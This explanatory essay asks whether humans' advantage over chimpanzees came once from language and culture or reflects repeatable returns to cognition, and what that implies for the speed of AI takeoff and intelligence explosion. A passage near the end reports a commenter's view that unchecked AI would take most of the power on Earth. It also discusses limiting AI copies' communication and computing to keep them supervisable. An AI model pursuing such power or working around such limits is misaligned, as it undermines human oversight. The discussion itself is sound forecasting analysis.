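# Did human intelligence gain once from language and culture, or does better cognition keep paying?

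## The gap between humans and chimpanzees, and the question it raises

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived some six to eight million years ago. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with twigs, and their young learn such habits by watching their elders. Humans farm, write and practise medicine, and have landed on the Moon. This difference in what the two species achieve, the human-chimpanzee gap, seems far out of proportion to the biological difference, since a human brain is only three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's.

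The gap is between species, and individuals' test scores are a separate matter. A person alone in a forest who had learned nothing from anyone wouldn't build a rocket either.

One explanation is that human ancestors crossed a threshold when they began to pass knowledge on through language and, much later, writing, so that each generation could start from what the one before had worked out. A species can cross that threshold only once. A rival explanation is that humans gained mainly because they think better than chimpanzees, and that minds that thought better still would gain something similar again. Both explanations could be partly right, in which case the dispute is over how much each contributed. The answer matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), because they want to know what would happen if machines exceeded human ability.

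### Dates, brains and numbers

The date of the split between the human and chimpanzee lines comes mainly from comparing genomes. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, put it at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. They date the branching of the gorilla line to more than ten million years ago, so chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas. d’Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues (2026), in *Parting ways*, gathered 202 molecular estimates of the human-chimpanzee split published from 1967 to 2023 and found a median of 6.52 million years. When they pooled only the whole-genome studies and excluded dates too recent to fit widely accepted early human fossils, they got 8.0 million years.

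Estimates of the date of the split disagree partly because of how geneticists convert the number of differences between two genomes into years. The conversion requires a mutation rate and the average age of parents. Langergraber and colleagues measured the ages of chimpanzee parents directly and found an average of 24.6 years, higher than earlier studies had assumed (recounted in *Generation Length*, 2026). They estimated that the split happened seven to eight million years ago, though the puzzle is the same on either date.

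*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives a mean brain volume of 405 millilitres for chimpanzees and 1,330 for living people, a ratio of 3.3. The review *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* (2013) gives 385 and 1,350, a ratio of 3.5. Volume may overstate the difference. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024), humans have only about twice as many neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as other great apes do, though that is still some eight billion more.

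The human brain also did not keep growing up to the present. In the table that Tattersall and colleagues compiled, *Homo sapiens* from the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago, have an average brain volume of 1,499 millilitres, more than people have today. That average comes from 29 fossil skulls and may change, but it doesn't support the idea that farming, writing or rocketry arrived because brains were getting bigger at the time.

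Humans also vastly outnumber chimpanzees. The human population is 8.30 billion in 2026, according to *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED based on United Nations projections. For chimpanzees, *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (2025) gives fewer than 460,000, and *Human-Borne Pathogens* (2022) gives between 172,000 and 300,000 in the wild. These figures imply between 18,000 and 48,000 people for every chimpanzee. Around 1900, with perhaps a million chimpanzees and 1.6 billion people, there were about 1,600 people for every chimpanzee.

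Stone tools were by far the earliest of these inventions. Tattersall and colleagues credit them to australopiths, upright-walking relatives of early humans with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, before about 2.8 million years ago, and they find no matching growth in australopith brains. Language leaves no fossils, and proposed dates for it range from under 100,000 years ago to more than half a million. The date of writing is better established. Scribes in Mesopotamia kept records on clay a little over 5,000 years ago. Chinese printers used carved woodblocks by about the eighth century, and Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. If the human and chimpanzee lines split six million years ago, writing has existed for less than a thousandth of the time since, and Gutenberg's press for about a ten-thousandth.

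### Three differences at once

Humans differ from chimpanzees in the number of minds at work, in transfer (how well those minds pass on what they know), and in individual ability (what one mind can learn, understand and invent given the same access to knowledge as others). Transfer depends on transmission fidelity, the chance that one individual copies a skill or idea correctly from another. When fidelity is high enough, a population can build up cumulative culture, the knowledge and skills that people pass on and improve until they exceed what any one individual could invent alone.

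The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem this creates for explaining the gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He pointed out that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, so the advantage of a single human brain might be smaller than the Moon landing suggests. He compared the problem to an investment portfolio that returned 20 per cent last year: the more of that return the stocks earned, the less the bonds can have earned. Likewise, in explaining why humans have nuclear weapons, the more credit someone gives to any one of large populations, writing and better brains, the less remains for the other two.

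Yudkowsky then had an imaginary opponent object that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years, if brain-computer interfaces let them pass skills directly to one another. Good transfer does little for minds that cannot grasp or produce anything worth transferring, and a gifted mind with nobody to learn from spends its life rediscovering basics. The portfolio comparison fails here because ability and transfer depend on each other, rather than adding up like stocks and bonds.

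The number of minds also depends on the other factors. Eight billion people are alive because earlier people developed agriculture and medicine and taught them to others, while chimpanzee numbers have fallen partly because humans hunt them and clear their forests. Population is therefore partly a result of the gap, and listing it only as a cause counts part of the outcome twice.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

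The difficulty is easier to see in an example with made-up scores. Suppose a single number measured everything a species achieves, and population stayed fixed.

| | Poor transfer | Good transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower individual ability** | 1 | 2 |
| **Higher individual ability** | 3 | 1,000 |

A species starts with a score of 1 and ends at 1,000. If transfer improves first, it doubles the score to 2, and the later rise in ability multiplies that by 500. If ability improves first, it triples the score to 3, and transfer then multiplies that by about 333. The starting point, the end point and the two improvements are the same in both histories. Someone who thinks language came last will conclude that it did nearly everything, and someone who thinks a better brain came last will conclude the same about the brain, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

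If the two improvements had worked independently, the final score would have been 2 × 3 = 6. The remaining factor of about 167 comes from combining them. One can still divide the credit by averaging each improvement's contribution over the two possible orders, a rule game theorists call the Shapley value. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count equally, ability gets 53 per cent of the credit and transfer 47. But a different rule would give a different split. With population as a third factor, there would be six orders to consider.

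"Returns to cognition" are how much more a species achieves when individual ability rises and other things stay equal. In the table, those returns are threefold where transfer is poor and five-hundredfold where it is good. So a person could grant that language set off the human takeover and still hold that, with language in place, the returns to cognition are higher than ever. Even if someone could divide the credit for past gains between language and ability, we still wouldn't know what the next improvement would bring. A second rise in ability of the same size might take the score from 1,000 to 500,000, or to 1,100, and both fit the four numbers in the table equally well.

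### One-time and repeatable gains

A forecaster therefore needs to know whether this kind of gain can recur. A one-time gain comes from first crossing a threshold and cannot be repeated. A repeatable gain recurs, in similar proportion, each time cognition improves further. Learning to read a language is a fair example of a one-time gain, since it makes every book in that language readable and can happen only once. A better memory is closer to a repeatable gain, because a reader whose memory improved again would again get more out of the books. Even a repeatable gain might run out after recurring several times.

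In a section of his report titled "One-Time Gains", Yudkowsky set out an argument in order to rebut it. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, the argument goes, the great returns of human intelligence may be mostly a one-time gain, and we should not expect them to increase with larger brains or better cognitive algorithms (the procedures a brain or computer uses to process information).

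### How the question came out of a debate about AI

The background to that report was a dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In late 2008 they argued, in a long series of blog posts, over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the posts together with the later report.

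Hanson brought up chimpanzees within the first few days, while discussing an imaginary company called UberTool. It would use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it could emerge and dominate most industries. He compared it with the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer whose team pursued the same plan of self-improving tools. The team showed the public the mouse and hypertext in 1968 but lost most of its funding a few years later. As precedents for a small group that did take over, Hanson listed humans displacing chimpanzees, farmers displacing hunters and industry displacing farming. He added that farming and industry had left the winners less far ahead than some earlier innovations had, mainly because information leaked more easily and rivals could copy it.

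Yudkowsky did not accept the list. He replied that farming "sets too low a standard", and that human brains succeeded in taking over where Engelbart failed because earlier wins helped to secure later ones and output quickly became input. The two were already disagreeing about what kind of event the rise of humans had been.

The debate builds on an older idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design still better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion, and the term now covers any self-reinforcing process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Yudkowsky asked how large the returns on such reinvestment would be, and he explained why the answer matters using k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of new neutrons each neutron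 produces in a pile of uranium. For minds, k would be the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. One initial unit would then lead to a total improvement of 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2, and if k is 0.9, it never exceeds 10. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes, depending on k. If k is below 1, the process fizzles. If it is slightly above 1, the result is what he called combustion, steady growth like that of the world economy. If it is well above 1, the result is an explosion. The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes because a small share of its neutrons emerged late. With the same k and no need to wait for those neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth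 of a second.

Takeoff is forecasters' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human capability to far beyond it, and they disagree about how fast and abrupt it would be. The human-chimpanzee gap matters to this dispute because there is so little other evidence. As Yudkowsky remarked, all the most impressive returns on better cognition come from a single species. A few million years of natural selection and a brain three to four times larger separate termite fishing from the Moon landing. If those returns are repeatable, an AI as far above humans in cognition as humans are above chimpanzees might open a comparable gap in achievement. If the gain was one-time, the human-chimpanzee gap is no guide to what lies above the human level. That would remove one argument for a fast takeoff without showing that takeoff must be slow, and forecasters would have to rely on other evidence, such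 as the record of computer chess or the growth of computing power.

Nobody can rerun human evolution with the improvements in a different order, so the more promising evidence comes from cases where one factor differed and the others stayed roughly the same. Writing and printing changed how well people passed on knowledge while their brains did not grow. People with access to the same libraries differ in what they can do with the knowledge in them. Young children can take the same tests as apes before school has taught them most of their culture's knowledge.

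## The case that the large gain came once

Yudkowsky's fullest statement of the one-time view, which he meant to rebut, is a "combined argument" that joins considerations other writers usually give separately. Broken into steps, it goes like this:

1. Most of the human-chimpanzee gap comes from large numbers of humans sharing knowledge. Only a small part comes from what one human brain could do alone.
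2. Sharing knowledge well enough for it to accumulate is a threshold, and crossing it brings a much larger gain than sharing more efficiently afterwards.
3. Individual humans do differ in kind from individual chimpanzees in that some of them can grasp abstractions such as algebra. This too is a threshold.
4. Humans have crossed both thresholds, and no others like them lie ahead.
5. Take these one-time gains away, and little of the gap remains as evidence for returns to cognition.
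6. So the gap gives no reason to expect that an AI with better cognition would outdo humans by as much as humans outdo chimpanzees.

The claims about what produced the gap and about thresholds in the human past are empirical. The claim that no more thresholds lie ahead is a forecast, and the conclusion about AI is an extrapolation from the past.

If the gap came from thresholds that humans have already crossed, it is poor evidence about what better cognition will bring, whether or not more thresholds exist. The stronger claim that no second leap will happen requires showing that no thresholds remain, which is much harder.

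The subtraction is the weak step, because nobody can cleanly separate the contributions of brains and sharing if each multiplies the other's effects. But a defender of the one-time gain can do without it. Better brains and language could come together for the first time only once, even if they achieved little separately and a great deal together.

Yudkowsky thinks the claim about abstraction is much weaker than the claim about sharing, partly because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. Most defenders of the one-time view also rely mainly on the claim about sharing.

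### Why a little sharing might bring most of the gain

Humans share knowledge badly. Students forget much of what they hear, and a good part of an expert's skill is lost when she dies. There seems to be plenty of room for improvement, and it isn't obvious why the first step should have been worth more than all the later ones.

Yudkowsky supplied a possible reason, using the example of a civilisation of a hundred million people whose achievements depend on the largest body of work that any one of them can draw on. He calls the share of one mind's results that other minds can build on "cumulation". He gave no formula, but a simple one reproduces his example. If each of N minds draws on one unit of its own work plus a share c of everyone else's, each draws on 1 + c(N − 1) units.

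| Number of minds | Cumulation | Work one mind can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | about 1 million |
| 100 million | 99% | about 99 million |

When a hundred million minds go from sharing none of their knowledge to sharing 1 per cent, their total grows a millionfold. Going from 1 per cent to 99 multiplies it by a further 99. A thousand minds that share 1 per cent have a larger total than a hundred million that share nothing, but a smaller one than a hundred million that also share 1 per cent, and would still have a smaller one if they shared everything. So AI systems that passed on knowledge without loss might gain much less from it than human ancestors gained from starting to share at all, although a 99-fold improvement would still be enormous.

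The result depends on the formula, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. This one adds up what contemporaries know. Suppose instead that each generation keeps a share c of everything the previous one knew and adds one unit of its own. The total then approaches 1/(1 − c). That is 1.01 if each generation keeps 1 per cent and 100 if it keeps 99 per cent, so nearly all of the gain comes as copying approaches perfection. Real cultures spread knowledge both among contemporaries and between generations, so arithmetic alone can't establish that humans have already had most of the gain.

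### What people can do without their culture

The claim that human success came mostly from sharing knowledge has better support. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) defended it in *The cultural niche* against an older account by Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. In that account, humans live in a "cognitive niche". They reason about cause and effect, try things out in their heads, and devise tools, traps and poisons on the spot to suit their surroundings. Individuals come up with these inventions, and learning from others makes the inventions easier to acquire.

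Boyd and colleagues asked readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in Arctic Canada, where the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit there made their boots waterproof with a complicated double stitch, using bone needles that left holes narrower than the thread. They had no trees, so they heated their snow houses by burning seal fat in soapstone lamps. They also had no springy wood for long bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn and antler, and lashed a web of sinew to the back to take the strain. These skills are a small part of what a stranded person would need to know, and Boyd and colleagues doubt that anyone could work it all out alone.

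Two expeditions to King William Island provide something like a test. Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years, and became trapped in the ice at the island. When food ran short, the men abandoned the ships and tried to walk out, and all of them died. They were as intelligent as anyone and had about two years to work out how to live there. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the island in 1903. He and his crew spent two winters there and survived, after he went to the Netsilik to learn how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds.

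This comparison holds the brain fixed and varies what people know, so it is good evidence that a human brain isn't enough by itself. It can't show that the brain contributes little, because being able to learn from others is part of individual ability. Amundsen still had to understand what the Netsilik taught him, and a chimpanzee would not have learned to use dog sleds from them.

A case from northwest Greenland is stronger evidence, because the people involved already knew the area. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, who were by custom buried with their belongings. The survivors lost the kayak, the bow and the leister, a three-pronged fishing spear. They could no longer hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful char in the local streams. They remembered that such tools existed but could not recreate them for some forty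 years. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their shrinking population began to grow.

Cultures can also accumulate knowledge that nobody in them understands. In *Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Henrich gave the example of bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Rinsing improves the taste but leaves enough cyanide to do harm over the years, and South American peoples developed a long process that removes it. When the plant reached Africa without this process, people ate it badly prepared and fell ill. Henrich thinks the full process could have spread because families who prepared the root more thoroughly did better and their neighbours copied them. He also cited interviews with Hadza hunters in Tanzania, who make good bows and know how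 to use them but couldn't explain some of the mechanics that matter most. If selection among copied habits can produce a good bow, the bow's quality is weaker evidence of its maker's reasoning than it may seem.

This mechanism explains cassava processing more convincingly than it explains spacecraft. Blind copying and selection is slow, and engineers who send a probe to Mars rely on theories that at least some of them understand. Boyd and colleagues were explaining how humans had spread to almost every habitat on land by about 5,000 years ago. They thought the average human was probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, and denied only that this was enough to explain the spread. Thomas Morgan's summary of the dispute for the website Becoming Human likewise describes the cultural niche as a combination of individual and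 collective thinking. To argue that the large gain came only once, one would also have to show that individual thinking contributed little, or at least that better individual thinking is unlikely to bring a similar gain again.

### How culture got started and what it did to brains

In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich, now a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, asks why other animals haven't built up cultures of their own if learning from others is so useful. He calls this the startup problem. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. An animal can use more of it to solve problems for itself or to learn from others, but where hardly any culture exists, the others don't know much worth learning, so natural selection favours solving problems alone. A stock of knowledge can't build up without good social learners, but becoming one gives an animal no advantage until that stock exists.

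Henrich told Patel that several things probably helped human ancestors past this obstacle two to three million years ago. The climate began to fluctuate more. Learning from others is most useful when conditions change at a moderate pace, because genes can carry the necessary instincts when change is very slow, and the older generation's knowledge is useless when it is very fast. Human ancestors were also apes living on the ground, with hands that could use tools. Predators on the African savanna may also have driven them into large groups, perhaps of a few hundred, and a larger group was more likely to include somebody doing something worth copying. The account is speculative, but it explains why a very useful ability could be rare.

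Henrich argues that once knowledge began to accumulate, it changed the bodies and brains of the people who carried it. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* he points to cooking, which partly digests food before it is eaten, and which he thinks is why humans have small stomachs and short colons for primates of their size. He also attributes the threefold growth of the brain over the last two million years to culture. People needed to acquire, store and organise more and more cultural information, and those who could do so left more descendants. These descendants could carry more culture, which again favoured larger brains. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, include the long human childhood among the things culture changed. Henrich thinks language developed gradually as part of this feedback loop, perhaps starting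 with a couple of hand gestures. According to *Book Review*, a reader's review of his book, he calls the start of the process "crossing the Rubicon" because there was no turning back.

The loop helps the one-time view explain why human brains grew so much, which looks like evidence that better cognition is useful. On Henrich's account, it was useful because there was a growing stock of knowledge to absorb, and that stock could begin only once. But his account also says that better brains continued to bring benefits for two million years, as long as culture kept supplying more to learn. There is more to learn now than ever, so someone could accept everything Henrich says about the past and still expect better cognition to keep bringing benefits.

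Henrich told Patel that over the last 10,000 years "we've actually been getting dumber", and he thinks the shrinking of the human brain since the Pleistocene is evidence of this. He suggests that people in large societies specialise, so no one has to learn every skill. Similarly, individual ants have smaller brains in species with specialised castes. He also pointed out that Neanderthals had larger brains than the modern humans who displaced them, and that ancient DNA suggests Neanderthals lived in much smaller groups.

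The evidence from brain size is weak, however. Henrich put the correlation between brain size and IQ at only 0.24, so differences in size go with about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. A slightly smaller brain might work as well or better. Patel mentioned a study of ancient DNA that found selection over the same 10,000 years for gene variants associated with education. Henrich replied that nobody went to school 8,000 years ago, and that such variants might help people sit still rather than think.

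### From the human past to AI

Several writers have applied the argument to AI. In 2020 Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, disputed the common idea that AI will compare to humans as humans compare to chimpanzees. He grants that humans outperform chimpanzees at a wide range of mental tasks, but he thinks the differences that matter today are symbolic language and cumulative technology, and that each was a step from zero to one. For example, people can discover evolution by natural selection only once, and he doubts that any later refinement of biology could match that discovery. Likewise, humans went from harvesting no energy beyond their food to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. They can harvest more, but Vinding calls that a difference of quantity.

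He adds that the leap happened long after the two lineages split. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics as people do now, but lacked a culture that could teach it. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich observe in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited cognition and no cultural learning. If humans had the brains before they made the more complex artefacts, a change in brains can't fully explain the leap.

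The late date is also a problem for Vinding. He describes the leap as gradual and says it has accelerated in recent centuries, but a leap that is still speeding up doesn't look much like a threshold humans have finished crossing. His "one" also seems to include everything people have learned so far, from the earliest words to particle accelerators. By that reckoning, a writer in 1700 could have said that humanity had gone from zero to one and that only refinements remained. Vinding's point is easier to defend if it concerns only the start of accumulation, which did happen only once. But then most of the growth in human power came afterwards, in steps he would have to call quantitative.

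Vinding also uses chess to question a popular scale of intelligence that puts a rat at 30, a chimpanzee at 60, a village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100, with AI hundreds of points higher. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a beginner scores about 300 and Magnus Carlsen reached a record of 2,882. Estimates put the best possible player at around 3,600, so the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and the best possible player. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997, with a million times more computing power.

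Chess is evidence that the range of human ability can be wide, which counts against the idea that AI must pass through it very quickly. It is weaker evidence about how far ability can extend beyond the human range. Chess has a ceiling because a player who never makes a mistake can't improve, whereas science and engineering have no known ceiling of that kind. Vinding concedes that chess is a limited game and may not represent other abilities.

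Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, reached a similar view after reading Henrich. He argues that a lineage can go a very long time without accumulating culture, but that its powers shoot up soon after it starts to accumulate even a little. Accumulating slightly faster after that doesn't bring the same jump. Early humans built a civilisation that owed nothing to other animals, whereas an AI slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge would work within the human economy. Barnett compares such an AI to a brilliant professor, or to a worker whom employers can easily copy. It might greatly speed up research and production without founding a rival civilisation.

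That argument depends heavily on the word "slightly". Barnett's picture is plausible if the first AI systems to surpass humans do so by a small margin and improve in steps. An AI that accumulated knowledge a thousand times faster than people do would be a different case, and we can't tell from human history which to expect.

*How Smart Are Humans?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this case using an invented number. It supposes that only humans have an innate capacity for complex language, as the linguist Noam Chomsky holds, and that humans are otherwise about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. The author thinks this roughly fits everything we observe. If so, most of the human advantage came from a single discrete difference, and we should perhaps expect "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". The author calls the post free speculation and adds in the comments that orangutans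 with language might, given time, outcompete humans without it.

Nobody has measured anything like that 1.5. The argument depends only on the number being possible, and a larger one might fit what we observe just as well.

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, took a more radical position in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay at length. Chollet argued that intelligence is "necessarily part of a broader system", so nobody can make a brain in a jar arbitrarily intelligent regardless of its situation. He also denied that intelligence is general, saying that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. As evidence for the role of culture, he cited feral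 children, who grow up without human company and, he said, can no longer acquire language or human behaviour when they return to society.

Feral children are a poor test because there are few good records of them, and neglect or disability may explain much of what observers saw. Yudkowsky also replied that an animal raised without light develops a poor visual cortex, yet nobody concludes from this that the ability to see is stored in the surroundings. Human children have always grown up among other humans, so evolution had no reason to build brains that could develop without them. *How Smart Are Humans?* also mentions feral children but says that the argument doesn't depend on them, only on the much less controversial claim that language is a great advantage in itself.

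### What defenders of the view allow

The one-time view does not imply that AI will stop at about the human level, or that it will be safe. Vinding says his essay is not an argument for complacency about AI risks. He wants readers to assign lower odds to one scenario, in which a single AI suddenly becomes far more competent than the rest of the world. Barnett expects AI to greatly speed up technological progress.

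In the comments on *How Smart Are Humans?*, a reader objected that AI systems could pass on knowledge far better than people do, by copying whole minds. The author agreed, adding that such systems could also run faster and return to a saved earlier state, and that in every plausible scenario unchecked AI would end up with most of the power on Earth. But the author thought the source of the advantage would still matter. If it came from numbers and speed, people could prevent copies from communicating freely while still getting useful work out of them, and could slow their growth by limiting computing power, memory and data. Another commenter thought the source unimportant, because a group of AIs that is collectively far smarter than any group of humans would be about as hard to supervise as one very intelligent machine.

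Henrich, whose work the others rely on most, doesn't draw the conclusion about AI. Patel suggested to him that AI systems could copy everything they know, exchange it without words and exist in the billions, and asked whether, by Henrich's own theory, this would make the world unrecognisable. Henrich said he had no strong opinions on this, but he saw "great potential for expanding the collective brain", his term for a population of connected minds. He questioned whether perfect copying would be good for invention. He said many innovations began when somebody copied a thing wrongly and got something better, and that a practice that works now may fail a decade later because circumstances have changed. He thought running many different variants might solve the problem.

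## The case that better cognition keeps paying

People who expect better cognition to keep bringing gains start from the premise that sharing knowledge does little for minds that can't grasp it. Yudkowsky's example is sharing linear algebra among chimpanzees. He thinks chimpanzees can't represent even the number thirty-seven. If he is right, a million chimpanzees with a perfect connection between them still couldn't share that number.

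Researchers who give culture most of the credit accept this too. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Henrich and colleagues (2018) built a computer model of how learning from others might have evolved. In the model, brain size limits how much an individual can know. Populations that relied on learning from others built up more knowledge if their members were also fairly good at working things out alone. But if members were too good at working things out alone, learning from others rarely became common.

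This joint dependence shows that humans needed their ability to get where they are, which a defender of the one-time gain can accept. For gains to recur, extra ability has to stay useful beyond the minimum. Eyesight doesn't meet that condition for reading, because a reader who can already make out print won't read better with sharper eyes. A business example from Yudkowsky is relevant here, though he uses it to explain how larger brains and better algorithms raise each other's value. An innovation that costs a million dollars and improves every process by 1 per cent is a terrible purchase for a company worth ten million dollars but a great one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, better thinking is worth more now than it was in the Stone Age if it improves everything a civilisation does by some percentage, but not if it stops helping beyond a minimum, as eyesight does for reading.

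### The cognitive niche

In his 2010 paper *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together, each raising the benefit of the others. The defences of plants and animals, such as shells, poisons and speed, change only over many generations, but people who reason about cause and effect can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within one lifetime. Know-how is also unusually good to trade, because whoever gives it away still has it. Language therefore makes knowledge more valuable, and knowledge gives people more reason to talk and cooperate.

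Pinker was also addressing a puzzle raised by Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace could not see why selection would have given foragers brains capable of higher mathematics. Pinker argues that people take concepts that evolved for thinking about objects, forces, places and other minds, apply them by metaphor to abstract subjects, and combine them in new ways. If he is right, an ability that evolved for hunting and gathering turned out to be far more valuable for other purposes.

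That gives some support to the case for further returns but doesn't settle it. Metaphor and combination might be a one-time threshold that humans have already crossed, and Pinker has long been sceptical of warnings about superintelligent AI. Franklin's men could reason about cause and effect and still died on King William Island, which is a problem for any version of the theory that relies heavily on individual reasoning.

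### Why expect the gains to stop here?

Yudkowsky is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed thresholds, but he doubts that all the big ones lie in the past. Every improvement is in a sense a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice and a species can't acquire the same helpful mutation again. The history of life and technology is a long series of such gains. The fact that one of them can't be repeated is therefore no reason to think that nothing comparable will follow, and Yudkowsky sees no justification for expecting the gains to stop at any particular point.

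This argument works well against Vinding's example of evolution by natural selection. People could discover natural selection only once, but the same was true of the germ theory of disease, and they still discovered that. But some kinds of discovery do run out. After explorers reached Antarctica, there were no new continents left to find. We need a reason to think that improvements in thinking are more like inventions than like continents.

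Yudkowsky sees no known reason why minds should suddenly become much harder to improve just above the human level. He points out that human thinking has obvious defects. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they play chess with a visual system that evolved for spotting tigers. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. Yudkowsky calculates that if humans had talked without a break for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about a trillion remarks, each able to build on the one before. A 2013 processor could carry out a trillion operations in sequence in about a quarter of an hour, though he acknowledges that an operation such as a multiplication is much simpler than a remark.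 Humans also cannot rewrite their own mental procedures or add hardware to their brains.

These defects are good evidence that better minds are possible, but weaker evidence that such minds would achieve far more, because people have already found ways around some of them. A person with a pocket calculator can multiply three-digit numbers, and engineers use computers for long calculations they can't do themselves. A mind with these abilities built in would presumably use them more fluently, but the question is how much more it would achieve as a result. Yudkowsky also concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a supposed one-time gain, which makes both the one-time view and his own hard to test.

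A reader's comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, a LessWrong post, uses the human-chimpanzee gap to challenge people who deny that AI could pull far ahead. The post argues that progress is mostly smooth because brains are already reasonably efficient and intelligence uses computing power in predictable ways. The commenter objects that the same reasoning seems to imply that humans could not have pulled far ahead of other animals, which they did. A defender of the one-time view can reply that if culture produced most of the gap, humans could have pulled ahead even though ape and human brains were both efficient. The objection works only against someone who already agrees that the gap came from better brains.

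### What the growth of the brain implies

Yudkowsky's most original argument starts from the brain's energy use. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the calories the body burns at rest, and 65 per cent in newborns, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. The body could use that energy for something else, such as fighting disease. In a species roughly in balance with its surroundings, an extra unit of energy should add about as much to an animal's reproductive success whether it goes to the brain or the immune system. If it added much more in the immune system, natural selection would favour animals with smaller brains and better defences.

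Suppose a mutation then lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. The species may evolve a smaller brain and save the energy, or it may evolve a larger one and think more, since thinking now takes less energy. Which happens depends on how quickly the benefits of extra thinking fall off. In the same way, someone who buys efficient light bulbs will spend less on lighting if their rooms are already bright enough, but may spend more than before if they wanted more light. Economists call this increase the Jevons paradox. If human ancestors could already outwit every deer they met, and had no other use for intelligence, better brain wiring should have led to smaller brains.

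Bottlenecks inside the brain could have had the same effect. Yudkowsky illustrates them with hot dogs. Each bun takes one unit of work, as does the first sausage, but every further sausage takes one unit more than the last. Nine hot dogs then take 9 units for the buns and 45 for the sausages, so a cook who can do 54 units of work can make nine. If the buns took no work, nine hot dogs would take 45 units, but ten would take 55, so the cook still couldn't make a tenth. If some part of the brain scaled as badly as the sausages, making another part more efficient would have added hardly any thought, and a smaller brain would have been more advantageous.

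The brains of human ancestors grew even though larger brains needed more energy. Yudkowsky concludes that better thinking continued to bring substantial reproductive benefits, and that more brain tissue continued to improve thinking.

A model simpler than any a biologist would use shows how much follows from this. Let q be the cognitive work a brain does and e its efficiency, the work it does per unit of size. The brain's size is then q/e, and we can let the burden of having it equal its size. Let the benefit be q^s/s, where s is below 1. The lower s is, the faster the benefit of extra work falls off.

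The best amount of work is the amount at which one more unit would bring exactly as much as it costs, so that q^(s−1) = 1/e. Solving for q gives e^(1/(1−s)). Dividing by e gives the best brain size, which is e^(s/(1−s)). The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles. (At s = 0 the formula for the benefit breaks down, and the natural logarithm of q takes its place.)

| s | Value of one more unit after cognitive work doubles | Best brain size after efficiency doubles | Cognitive work after efficiency doubles |
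|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 84% of before | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0 | 50% | unchanged | 2 times |
| −1 | 25% | 0.71 times | 1.41 times |

A more efficient brain grows if s is above 0, that is, if doubling the cognitive work cuts the value of one more unit by less than half. So if greater efficiency drove brain growth, returns can't have been falling as steeply as in the bottom row. They could still have been falling, since they fall in every row.

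The model also shows why the size of the increase in brain size is weak evidence about s. If s is 0.5, a brain four times as large implies that efficiency rose fourfold. If s is 0.25, efficiency must have risen 64-fold, and if s is 0.75, only about 1.6-fold. Nobody knows how much more efficient the brains of human ancestors became, so nobody can work out s. Yudkowsky admits that his argument supports very few quantitative conclusions.

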